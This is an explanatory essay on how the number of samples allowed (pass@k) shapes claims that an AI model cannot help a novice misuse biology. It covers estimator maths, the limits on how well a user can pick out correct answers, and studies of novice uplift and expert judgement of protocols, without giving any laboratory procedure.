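# How many samples to allow when claiming that an AI model cannot help a novice do dangerous biology

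## What does it mean to say a model cannot help a novice do biology?

Many of the leading AI companies test whether their large language models can help someone misuse biology. They ask a model questions about laboratory work, have it write or repair protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), and grade its answers. From the grades they draw a conclusion about people, for instance that the model would give little real help to someone without training. That conclusion depends on how many answers the person may request from the model for one task, which is called the *sampling budget*, k.

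Suppose that a model correctly answers a certain question, such as why an experiment failed, 5% of the time. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary. The chance that a single try gives a correct answer, here 5%, is the *single-sample success rate*, p. The chance of getting at least one correct answer rises to 40% with ten tries and 99.4% with a hundred. Evaluators call these three figures pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. All three are calculated correctly, so an evaluator could quote pass@1 to claim that the model cannot answer the question or pass@100 to claim that it can.

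*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on the model and on how hard the evaluators worked to bring out its abilities, how they scored the answers, which threat they had in mind and how they sampled. Changing any of these changes the rate, even for the same model.

### The claim and the people in it

An *inability claim* states that a model cannot help a specified kind of user achieve a specified result. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual argument for one. A red team (people who play the part of the attacker) lists ways the model could cause unacceptable harm. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model able to cause those harms could also do, and shows that the model fails them even after extra training on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers' early safety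 arguments would mostly take this form, and that developers would rely on it less as models crossed dangerous thresholds. Whether a model fails a task depends on how many samples it is allowed. For example, a model that gets a proxy task wrong 95 times in 100 will probably fail with one sample (k = 1) but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 samples (k = 100).

The claim also depends on who counts as a *novice*, and researchers do not agree on that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defined a novice as someone with little or no experience with complex biological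 experiments, and some of its participants had studied English or philosophy. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required at least one college course in the life sciences and excluded anyone with a finished biology degree. A philosophy graduate who never took biology could therefore be a novice in the second study but ineligible for the third. All three definitions describe a person with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, but their other differences could matter a good deal if the question is whether that person can spot a bad answer.

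*Uplift* is how much better a person performs with the model than a similar person does with only the internet. This comparison keeps evaluators from crediting the model with help that a search engine would also have given. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates uplift in knowledge, which shows in written plans and answers, from uplift in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and other living material.

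A model can help novices answer questions at a screen without helping them as much in the lab. Zhang's novices, working at a screen, were about four times as accurate with models as without. Hong's 153 novices spent eight weeks in a wet lab, where 5.2% of those with mid-2025 models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Chance could easily explain that difference, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, Hong and colleagues suspect that part of the gap between laboratory results and models' high scores on written tests is due to *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn by practice and demonstration and that written instructions do not fully convey, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Pass@k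 measures only whether a model gives a correct answer on the screen, so it does not show whether a novice could make the experiment work.

### How evaluators calculate pass@k

If one answer is right with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the answers are independent of one another, all k of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is whatever remains:

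pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 5%, 0.95^10 is about 0.60 and 0.95^100 is about 0.006. Subtracting each from 1 gives the 40% and 99.4% above. Pass@k rises quickly with k even for poor models. A model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@100 of 63%.

Nobody knows p in advance. Evaluators draw n answers, the *test size*, and count the number c that are correct. The test size belongs to the evaluator and the sampling budget to the imagined user, and the two need not be equal. The obvious move is to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that the result runs consistently low. They use this estimator instead:

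pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers, drawn from the n recorded answers, that contain no correct answer.

If an evaluator draws ten answers, finds two correct and wants pass@3, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of them include only wrong ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. Putting 2/10 into the first formula gives 48.8%, which is lower because that formula allows the same wrong answer to appear more than once in a group of three, while the estimator uses only groups of three different answers. The estimator is right on average because any k of the n answers are k independent draws from the model, so the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)^k.

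The estimator needs n to be at least as large as k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem to report pass@k for k up to 100. The estimator also returns zero for every k when no answer is correct (c = 0), so a small test can be badly misleading. At p = 5%, twenty answers will all be wrong 36% of the time. An evaluator could then truthfully report that the model never succeeded on a question where its true pass@100 is 99.4%.

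The formula applies to one question at a time, so using it on a test's average score can mislead. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small open model that solves problems in a mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. An average of 5% on a biology test is just as ambiguous. If the model has a 5% chance on every question, pass@100 is 99.4%. If it always gets one question in twenty right and never gets the others, pass@100 is still 5%, and the sample budget hardly matters.

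The choice of k can change which of two models looks more capable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) studies a common kind of training in which a program rewards a model for correct answers. This training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 tries.

### A measure from programming

Pass@k comes from research on writing computer programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that turned plain-language descriptions of each line of a program into code. It reported the system's "success rate at B", the share of programs it got right within B trials. Allowing 100 trials raised the rate from about a quarter to 44.7%. Chen's team, most of them at OpenAI, then used pass@k to evaluate Codex, an early code-writing model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one answer per problem and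 70.2% with 100.

A programmer can reach that second number in practice by using unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with a known result. The programmer can generate a hundred candidates, test them all and keep one that passes. Chen and colleagues stated that pass@k assumes an oracle, a perfect judge who picks the best of the k answers, and they measured what happens without one. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single answer. With a hundred answers, it solved 77.5% when unit tests chose among them and 44.5% when the researchers took the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability. The extra ninety-nine answers therefore added about 40 percentage points with tests and about 7 without them.

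*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines *coverage* as the chance that at least one of a model's samples is correct, and treats finding the correct one as a separate problem. In code and formal mathematics, where a program can check each answer, it found that more coverage meant more solved problems. Even these checks are imperfect. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) raised the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to about 775, GPT-4's score with one answer per problem fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, because the original tests had passed faulty programs.

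Biology usually has no equivalent of a unit test that runs in a second on a laptop. The closest check is the experiment itself, which takes time, materials and some of the skill that a novice lacks. Automated graders have not provided a substitute so far. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tried to qualify automatic checkers for biology assistants' answers, and none passed joint scoring on responses reserved for that test.

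### One answer or a hundred?

If a novice draws a hundred answers from the 5% model, about five will be right, but the wrong ones may look just as professional. A novice who cannot tell them apart and picks one at random has a 5% chance of picking a correct answer, the same as if they had drawn only one. Pass@100 overstates this novice's chances because it counts a success if any of the hundred answers is correct, even if the novice cannot tell which one. Hong and colleagues think this is a real handicap, because novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong or incomplete answer, or to see what they should ask next. Someone who can check answers a little will do better than 5%, but Iyengar shows that with an error-prone checker, the chance of ending up with a correct answer reaches a ceiling, however many answers the user draws.

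Pass@1 corresponds to a user who asks once and believes the reply. Few people with a serious purpose behave like that. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several models and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so they could ask follow-up questions and compare the models' answers. A test that allows only one reply leaves this out, so it may understate what a persistent user obtains. The same researchers say that such a test may also overstate what novices obtain, and some of their results point that way, because models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. Pass@1 is therefore not a safe lower bound, since a novice who uses a model clumsily can score below it.

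Another argument for allowing many samples is that a single dangerous answer could have serious consequences. For this reason, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological tests, expect that a model's maximum score will usually be worth reporting beside its mean. This is a good reason to report the maximum, but a weaker reason to treat it as what a novice would get. The graders used a marking scheme to find the best answer, and a novice would have to pick it out from the other samples without one.

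The disagreement is thus mostly about who the user is, and developers' safety frameworks also depend on this. The frameworks commit companies to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold, and Gupta and colleagues find that they largely require evidence about non-experts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one threshold, from the company G42, that concerns "an individual with only introductory biology experience". Other thresholds concern people with specialist training. A developer who tests a novice threshold at k = 100 may restrict a model that would have barely helped novices, which would hinder legitimate researchers somewhat. If the developer instead tests a specialist threshold at k = 1, it may release a model that a specialist could use by discarding the bad answers.

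*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators match their effort to the sophistication of the user they have in mind and register that match before the test. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the type of actor, describe how they sampled, and say which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability. Without the description of sampling, a reader who sees a score of 40% cannot tell whether the model succeeds 40% of the time on a single try or 5% of the time on each of ten tries.

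## How much do extra samples help someone who cannot check them?

Someone who draws ten answers from the 5% model has a 40% chance of getting at least one correct answer, but still has to pick it out. *Verified success* is the chance that the answer they finally pick is correct. It depends on p, k and the checker, which might be the user, a computer program or another AI. The checker's *true acceptance rate*, t, is how often it accepts a correct answer, and its *false acceptance rate*, f, is how often it accepts a wrong one.

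### Why verified success has a ceiling

Suppose the user reads the answers one at a time and stops at the first that passes the check. Each answer has a chance a = tp of being correct and accepted, and a chance f(1 − p) of being wrong and accepted. The chance that the user accepts it at all is the sum of these, s = a + f(1 − p). The user therefore ends up with a correct answer on the first reading with probability a, on the second with probability (1 − s)a, because they must have rejected the first, and so on. Adding up k such terms gives:

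verified success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Iyengar proves this formula for a user who reads all k answers and picks at random among the ones they accept. This is equivalent to reading the answers in random order and stopping at the first one they accept. The factor a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the other factor is the chance that the user accepts at least one answer. A user who rejects all k answers counts as a failure.

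Only the chance of accepting any of the samples grows with k, and it cannot exceed 1. Verified success therefore cannot exceed a/s, the *precision ceiling*. The table applies the formula to the 5% model, with acceptance rates chosen for illustration.

| Checker | t | f | k = 10 | k = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Weak checker | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
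| Skilled reader | 0.9 | 0.05 | 30% | 49% | 49% |
| Near-perfect test | 0.9 | 0.001 | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Perfect judge (pass@k) | 1 | 0 | 40% | 99.4% | 100% |

When t = f, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and a/s reduces to p. A user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones therefore does no better than someone who takes the first answer, however large k is, and can do slightly worse. With t = f = 0.5 and a single answer, the user rejects a correct answer half the time and has only a 2.5% chance of success. More samples raise this toward the 5% they would get by accepting the first answer. If wrong answers look more convincing to the user than right ones, f is larger than t and the ceiling is below p.

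The weak checker does somewhat better than chance but still reaches only 7.3%. The 5% model gives one correct answer for every 19 wrong ones. Checking multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 1.5 for the weak checker, so the answers that pass include 1.5 correct ones for every 19 wrong ones. To reach even odds, a checker would have to accept correct answers 19 times as readily as wrong ones, and the skilled reader falls just short at 18 times. Because the ceiling depends on the ratio t/f, rejecting half of the correct answers lowers it as much as accepting twice as many wrong ones.

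Poor checkers also stop benefiting from extra answers sooner. The weak checker has nearly reached its ceiling by the tenth answer, while the skilled reader reaches 95% of theirs by the 31st and the near-perfect test needs 64. False acceptances hardly matter, however, when the budget is very small and f is low. Iyengar proves a general bound showing this, and in the example a skilled reader with three answers succeeds 12.3% of the time, against 12.9% for a reader with the same t who never accepts a wrong answer. Pass@k is therefore fairly accurate for a skilled user with a few samples, but far off for an unskilled user with many.

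A checker can also choose how strict to be. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes checkers by their ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as strictness varies. If the skilled reader becomes much stricter, accepting only 30% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones, their verified success falls from 30% to 14% with ten answers but rises from 49% to 66% with a hundred. Being stricter helps with a hundred answers because the reader can wait for one they are sure of.

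Iyengar found this pattern in software agents that attempt to fix real bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering the fixes through an AI checker lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good fixes and the agent had no second attempt. A lenient filter was worth using with two attempts, and a stricter one was worth using with four or more. A large sample budget therefore helps most when people can already tell good answers from bad ones. Someone with t = f at every level of strictness gains nothing by being stricter.

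### When a wrong answer has a cost

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had described the same limit two years earlier. The researchers used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to the original unit tests. They used the original tests to select programs and the extended tests to judge whether those programs were correct. They found that several weaker models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

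They then asked how many attempts are worth making if accepting a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost between zero and eight points, and finding no passing program scored zero. With a loss of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough loss, the best number was zero, so the user would do better not to ask the model.

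The simple formula does not produce this result, which arises because problems differ in difficulty. The easy ones yield a correct program in the first few attempts, so the problems still unsolved after several rejections are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If every problem were equally hard, the next answer would have the same chances of being rightly or wrongly accepted as the first, however many had been rejected. Drawing another sample would then be either always worthwhile or never worthwhile.

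Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with rates they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Of the problems it was given, 58% were easy, and it solved 87% of the easy ones and 13% of the hard ones. A quarter of its wrong programs passed the tests. At these rates, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests and the second passes, the second is correct 58% of the time. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third is correct 42% of the time.

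The mechanism does not depend on code, so a rational novice might also stop after a few answers, but the numbers may not hold for biology. For some families of models the best number of attempts was much higher, and the researchers could not find an intuitive reason. They also had no evidence about how far a wrong answer sets a user back in any real use. In biology a wrong protocol wastes materials and perhaps weeks of work, a loss that one user may easily absorb and another may not be able to bear. The best number of attempts is also what a well-informed user would choose, and a novice who overrates their own judgement may go well past it.

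The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs from 17 models passed the original HumanEval tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is a share of wrong programs, whereas the finding that weaker models' passing programs are more often wrong is about a share of passing programs. Both can hold because a strong model makes few mistakes, so few of its passing programs are wrong even though its mistakes are harder to catch. If stronger models' mistakes in biology protocols are also harder to catch, a test of how well people spot errors in an old model's protocols will overstate how well they spot them in a new one's.

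### Coverage and selection in mathematics and code

In mathematics, a model's samples include a correct answer much more often than selection methods pick one. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset 10,000 times. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer that a separately trained model scored highest, and combining the two. The largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Iyengar, using the same samples, likewise finds that majority voting stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%.

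The vote added some 16 points to the model's single-answer accuracy of 27%. The gain came early, and the last 9,900 samples added almost nothing. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why. As the number of samples grows, a vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. In the paper's analysis of a smaller model, coverage reached 88% with 256 samples per problem, while the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64. Consensus@k scores the most common answer. Picking that answer requires no judgement, so a novice could do it wherever answers are short enough to tally.

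Correct answers seem possible to recognize. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, grade-school problems and judged over 90% of it valid, even on problems the model rarely got right. That reasoning could have helped a reader who knew the mathematics to identify correct answers.

In code, a better selector closes most of the gap. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 500 real software problems. One attempt solved 67.0% of them, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. An AI selector that criticized the candidates and compared them in pairs, without seeing the hidden tests, reached 76.4%. On harder MATH problems, a similar selector raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, and at least one attempt was correct on 75.0%. The large gap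 found in 2024 was therefore partly due to the weaker selectors used then.

How much of the possible gain a selector recovers depends on what it knows. In another experiment, the same researchers kept a fixed set of candidate fixes from a different model and changed only the information given to the selector. It recovered 40% of the possible gain when it could look at the surrounding code and 24% when it could not. The closest parallel in biology would be two people choosing from the same hundred protocols when only one of them knows the field.

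Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that more samples cannot replace that knowledge. Suppose a task has M possible answers, of which exactly one is bad, and a model gives each answer equally often. If M is large, nearly every answer is good, so coverage can be as high as one likes. But the samples look the same whichever answer is bad, so a user who sees only the samples learns nothing about which to avoid. In the paper's terms, coverage does not imply *identifiability*. To choose between any two answers, A and B, reliably better than a coin toss, the user would have to prefer B when A is bad and prefer A when B is bad. They cannot do both, because they have the same evidence in each case.

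The proof rules out only improvement on a blind pick, and a blind pick from this model would usually succeed because most of its answers are good. The proposition also assumes that the samples carry no clue about which answers are good. Samples from real models often do carry one, because the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one, which is why voting helped on MATH.

A more serious objection to the pessimistic rows of the table, from the same paper, is that repeating a check can turn a weak signal into a strong one if the checker is even slightly better than chance. Suppose the weak checker could judge each answer 101 times, independently each time, and go with the majority. Its acceptance rates would move from 0.6 and 0.4 to roughly 0.98 and 0.02, and its ceiling would rise from 7% to about 70%. But a novice's checks may not be independent, because a novice who misses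 an error after never having heard of the underlying problem will miss it every time. Iyengar proves that repetition changes nothing when every repeat gives the same verdict. Repetition therefore helps checkers whose mistakes are careless, but does little for those whose mistakes come from ignorance, which seems the more likely problem for a novice.

### How well the assumptions fit biology

The formula assumes that samples are independent and that the user makes one final choice without feedback. Applying it to an average over a set of tasks also assumes that every task is equally hard. None of these assumptions holds fully in biology, and depending on which one fails, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how much extra samples help.

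Bay and Yearick analysed five separate sessions in which a small model attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and this variation added a correlation of only 0.0007 between attempts. Once a problem's difficulty is accounted for, attempts at it are therefore almost independent, so the result of one is almost no help in predicting the next.

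The user's verdicts on different samples are linked. The 256 answers to a typical problem included only about thirteen different ones, and a reader who accepts one copy of an answer will accept the others too. Iyengar acknowledges that the formula ignores these duplicates and may therefore be inaccurate at large k. Protocols are long enough that two will rarely match word for word, but a hundred drafts from one model may well share the same mistaken step. A reader can reject all of those drafts if they know the step is wrong, but will otherwise be fooled by every one.

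This can make the formula much too pessimistic on average. The table assumes that the skilled reader accepts 5% of wrong answers on every task. Suppose instead that the reader rejects every wrong answer on 19 tasks in 20 and accepts every wrong answer on the twentieth. The average false acceptance rate is still 5%, but verified success with a hundred answers rises from 49% to 94%. To settle how much a large budget would help people, a study would therefore have to report how often they accept wrong protocols on each task, not just the average over all tasks.

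Duplicates create a small exception to the rule that a user who cannot check answers gains nothing from extra samples. If a hundred answers contain thirteen different ones, of which one is right, a user who picks blindly among the thirteen succeeds about 8% of the time, which beats 5%. Picking this way lowers the chance of success when the right answer is the common one, and the user does not know which situation they are in.

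Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect, because it keeps coverage below what the average p suggests. Bay and Yearick measure the spread of difficulty on a scale from 0, where all problems are equally hard, to 1, where the model solves each problem either always or never. Two Llama models scored between 0.41 and 0.61 on two sets of mathematics problems. Unequal difficulty also lowers verified success for anyone with some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If every task has a p of 5%, the skilled reader succeeds 49% of the time with a hundred answers. If half of the tasks have a p of 10% and the other half zero, the average is still 5%, but the skilled reader's success falls to 33%. A user who cannot tell the answers apart gets the average p in both cases.

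Difficulty seems to vary widely across biology tasks. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had three language models pick out genes from the results of a gene-expression analysis and compared their lists with those of a standard statistical program. Repeated runs usually produced identical lists, some of which had no gene in common with the program's. On a task like that p is practically zero, and a hundred samples would not help even a perfect judge. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, asked nine models five times each to find an inconsistency. Six found it in most of their runs, while two others missed it all five times, although five misses do not prove that p is zero.

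The assumption of a single final choice is probably the least realistic, and it makes the formula underestimate the user's chances. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts separate and expected that letting a model learn from earlier ones would help. Chatbot users do this whenever they ask a follow-up question. They can also try more than one answer in the laboratory. Someone who picks blindly but can make three physical attempts, each with a different answer from the 5% model, has a 14% chance that at least one of the protocols is correct. Extra physical attempts can therefore help this user in a way that extra samples on a screen cannot, provided that the user can carry out a protocol properly and recognize when it has worked.

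Long projects, by contrast, lower the user's chances, because the user has to choose well several times. Suppose a project needs five protocols in a row, each from a model that is right 5% of the time, and the user draws a hundred answers for each. By pass@100, the project would succeed 97% of the time. A user with the near-perfect test chooses correctly at all five steps 86% of the time. The skilled reader, at 49% per step, does so less than 3% of the time, and the undiscriminating user practically never does. These figures assume that the user finds out whether the protocols worked only at the end. If the user can see whether each step worked before starting the next, they can go back and choose again, and the skilled reader's chances rise well above 3%. How far they rise depends on whether the user can tell a bad protocol from their own bad technique.

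## Can people tell a working protocol by reading it?

The value of a large sampling budget depends on t and f, the rates at which a reader accepts correct and wrong answers. Researchers do not seem to have measured either rate directly for people reading laboratory protocols. They would have to show readers some protocols that work and some that fail, ask which ones the readers would use, and compare those choices with laboratory results. The existing evidence is indirect and covers how often novices are right when they feel sure, how well scientists predict whether published experiments will replicate, and how often experts find errors or agree about quality.

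### How well novices judge a model's answers

The most detailed evidence on novices comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied two groups. The first was ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, who answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with access to several models and tasks with only the internet. The second was 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills, who took on longer coding and design tasks. Each usually did one task, either with models or without.

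The questions came from eight task sets. Three sets, on virology, human pathogens and molecular biology, cover practical laboratory problems and require participants to pick out every true statement from a list. LAB-Bench tests research skills such as reading figures and troubleshooting protocols, World Class Biology requires short written answers, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions. The other two are a set of coding tasks and a long virology design task.

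After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with models.

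Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the virology test their scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on the human pathogens test from 10.4% to 41.3%. On the eighth, the long design task, novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given both groups the key paper for that task, which they think left less for a model to add. Only ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, so a few individuals' habits could have greatly affected those results.

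Of the novices with access to the models, 83.1% checked a model's output at least once before using it, and 51.9% expressed doubt at least once about which model's answer to believe. These figures come from participants' own notes, which another language model sorted into categories. They show that novices tried to check the output, but not whether their checks caught errors. A novice who sees two models contradict each other knows that at least one is wrong but still has to decide which.

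The study's closest proxy for judgement is confidence, which participants rated for each answer on a scale from 1 to 100. Novices with models were more accurate at a given level of confidence. When they gave a rating of 100, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without models. But most ratings from novices with models were between 90 and 100, so they were often certain and wrong.

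For a rough idea of what this could mean for sampling, suppose that a novice accepts an answer only when fully confident in it. Across five of the multiple-choice and short written sets, novices with models averaged about 33% (odds of 1 to 2), while their fully confident answers were right about 45% of the time (odds of 9 to 11). Full confidence therefore multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.7, close to the weak checker's ratio of 1.5 in the earlier table. Starting from the adjusted average of 17% instead gives a multiplier of about 4. For a model that is right 5% of the time, those two values of t/f would limit precision to about 8% and 17%.

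Neither figure is strong evidence, because confidence in a multiple-choice answer is only a proxy for recognizing a working protocol. The novices rated answers they had already worked on and chosen, whereas someone sorting through a hundred drafts has to judge each one afresh. The novices also had a list of statements to consider, but a protocol doesn't come with a list of its possible errors, and one wrong step can make it fail even if nearly all the others are right. The tests were probably easier than reading a protocol in these respects, but they were harsher in another, since a novice who misjudged a single statement got no credit for the rest.

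### Why models often outscored the people using them

On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices with access to models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. A novice who pasted in each question and copied out the reply should have scored about as well as the model. Novices who scored lower seem to have received correct answers from the model but not submitted them.

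One explanation is that the novices selected badly. They may have rejected a correct answer, or preferred a wrong one from another model. They may also have accepted most of a correct answer but changed one statement, which would have lost them all credit for the question. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better, as one would expect if novices' own corrections did more harm than good. But this is only a correlation. Novices may also defer most on questions where the models agree, which are probably the questions that models get right anyway.

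Other explanations do not involve judgement. The novices divided their messages among many models, with a third going to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they were not always using the model that scored best alone. The evaluators gave each model the full question in a standard form. A novice might have paraphrased it or asked about one part at a time, and so got worse answers. The novices' p in the formula would then have been lower than the models' test scores suggest. Most of the novices who answered the multiple-choice and short written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason to think that they did not cheat, but it also gave them little reason to work for the last few correct answers.

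The study's platform logged participants' queries to the chat models, so the records needed to separate these explanations may already exist. Researchers could count how often a correct answer appeared in a novice's chat but the novice submitted something else. This count would directly measure the loss from selection, at least for questions of this kind.

The loss did not occur on every test. On the human pathogens test, novices with models scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices scored 27.8%, above the best model's 21.1%. But some participants had found those questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

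Participants recorded their best guess every half hour. On most of the task sets, the scores of those with models improved over time, while the scores of those without models hardly changed. A budget of one answer would therefore be too small to represent even how these novices used models. The improvement could have come from better selection among answers, better questions or learning some biology. Only better selection would show that novices can pick out a correct answer from a large set.

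### How well experts judge published experiments

Trained scientists have long had to judge from a written description whether an experiment will work. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat key experiments from influential papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team selected 193 experiments from 53 papers and could not write a complete protocol for any of them from the paper alone. Seventeen experiments needed few clarifications from the original authors, 77 needed some, 60 needed a moderate number, and 39 needed what the team rated as strong or extreme clarification. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or did not reply.

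These results suggest that a model could reproduce a published method perfectly, and a grader could mark it correct, even though no one could repeat the experiment from it. Where a paper left a gap, the project's scientists sometimes filled it with the standard practice of the laboratory doing the work. A novice has no standard practice to fall back on, so a protocol that works for an expert may be useless to a novice. However, the scientists were trying to repeat each experiment closely enough to compare the results, while someone who only wants a procedure to work can fill a gap with anything that works.

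The team also had outside scientists review its protocols before starting laboratory work. During the work, 67% of the reviewed protocols still needed changes, and the team managed to make only 41% of those changes. It finished 50 of the 193 experiments. The 67% is the share of accepted protocols that needed changes, not the false acceptance rate f, which also depends on how many flawed drafts the reviewers caught. The reviewers may also have been right to accept some of the protocols that needed changes, since a protocol may only need adapting to the materials at hand.

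In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) come closer to measuring f. They asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast the results of the project's first six replications, all in mice. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as the original. Results were available for five of the six by the time of the paper, and none had succeeded by either standard.

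The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The experts averaged 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 a person would get by always saying 50%. When they forecast statistical significance and gave an answer other than 50%, they correctly predicted failure only 20% of the time, so they accepted about 80% of the experiments that went on to fail. With an f of 0.8, the ceiling for the 5% model would be about 6%, even for a reader who never rejected a correct answer.

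The same experts did much better on effect size, where 64% of their forecasts pointed the right way, so f depends heavily on the question. It also depends on the expert. Experts with stronger publication records were more accurate, but those whose own research was closest to the study were less accurate than other experts, and higher confidence was associated with worse forecasts. On the three studies that both groups judged, 30% of experts' forecasts of significance correctly predicted failure, compared with 24% of trainees'. That is a small advantage for years of experience, although the trainees came from competitive molecular biology programmes and were not novices in the sense used here.

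This study gives no information about t. Since all five replications failed, a person who predicted failure every time would have got a perfect score without being able to tell good experiments from bad. Five outcomes are also very few, however many people forecast them. A replication can also fail because the original finding was a fluke, even if the protocol was sound and the laboratory followed it well. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, describe a similar gap in the field as a whole. They compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks out ideas worth testing in patients, and they list as an open question how well it performs on the ideas it rejects.

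### Finding errors and agreeing on quality

More recent tests use protocols themselves, but in most of them experts explain a failure or grade against a marking scheme. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and three questions for each. Each question introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. Twelve other PhD experts then tried to find the mistakes. The 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, meaning about four in five of these experts scored no higher than that.

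Those experts already knew that something had gone wrong, unlike someone reading a new protocol. But they also had to name the mistake, and an expert can distrust a protocol without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. Their scores therefore do not give us a value of f.

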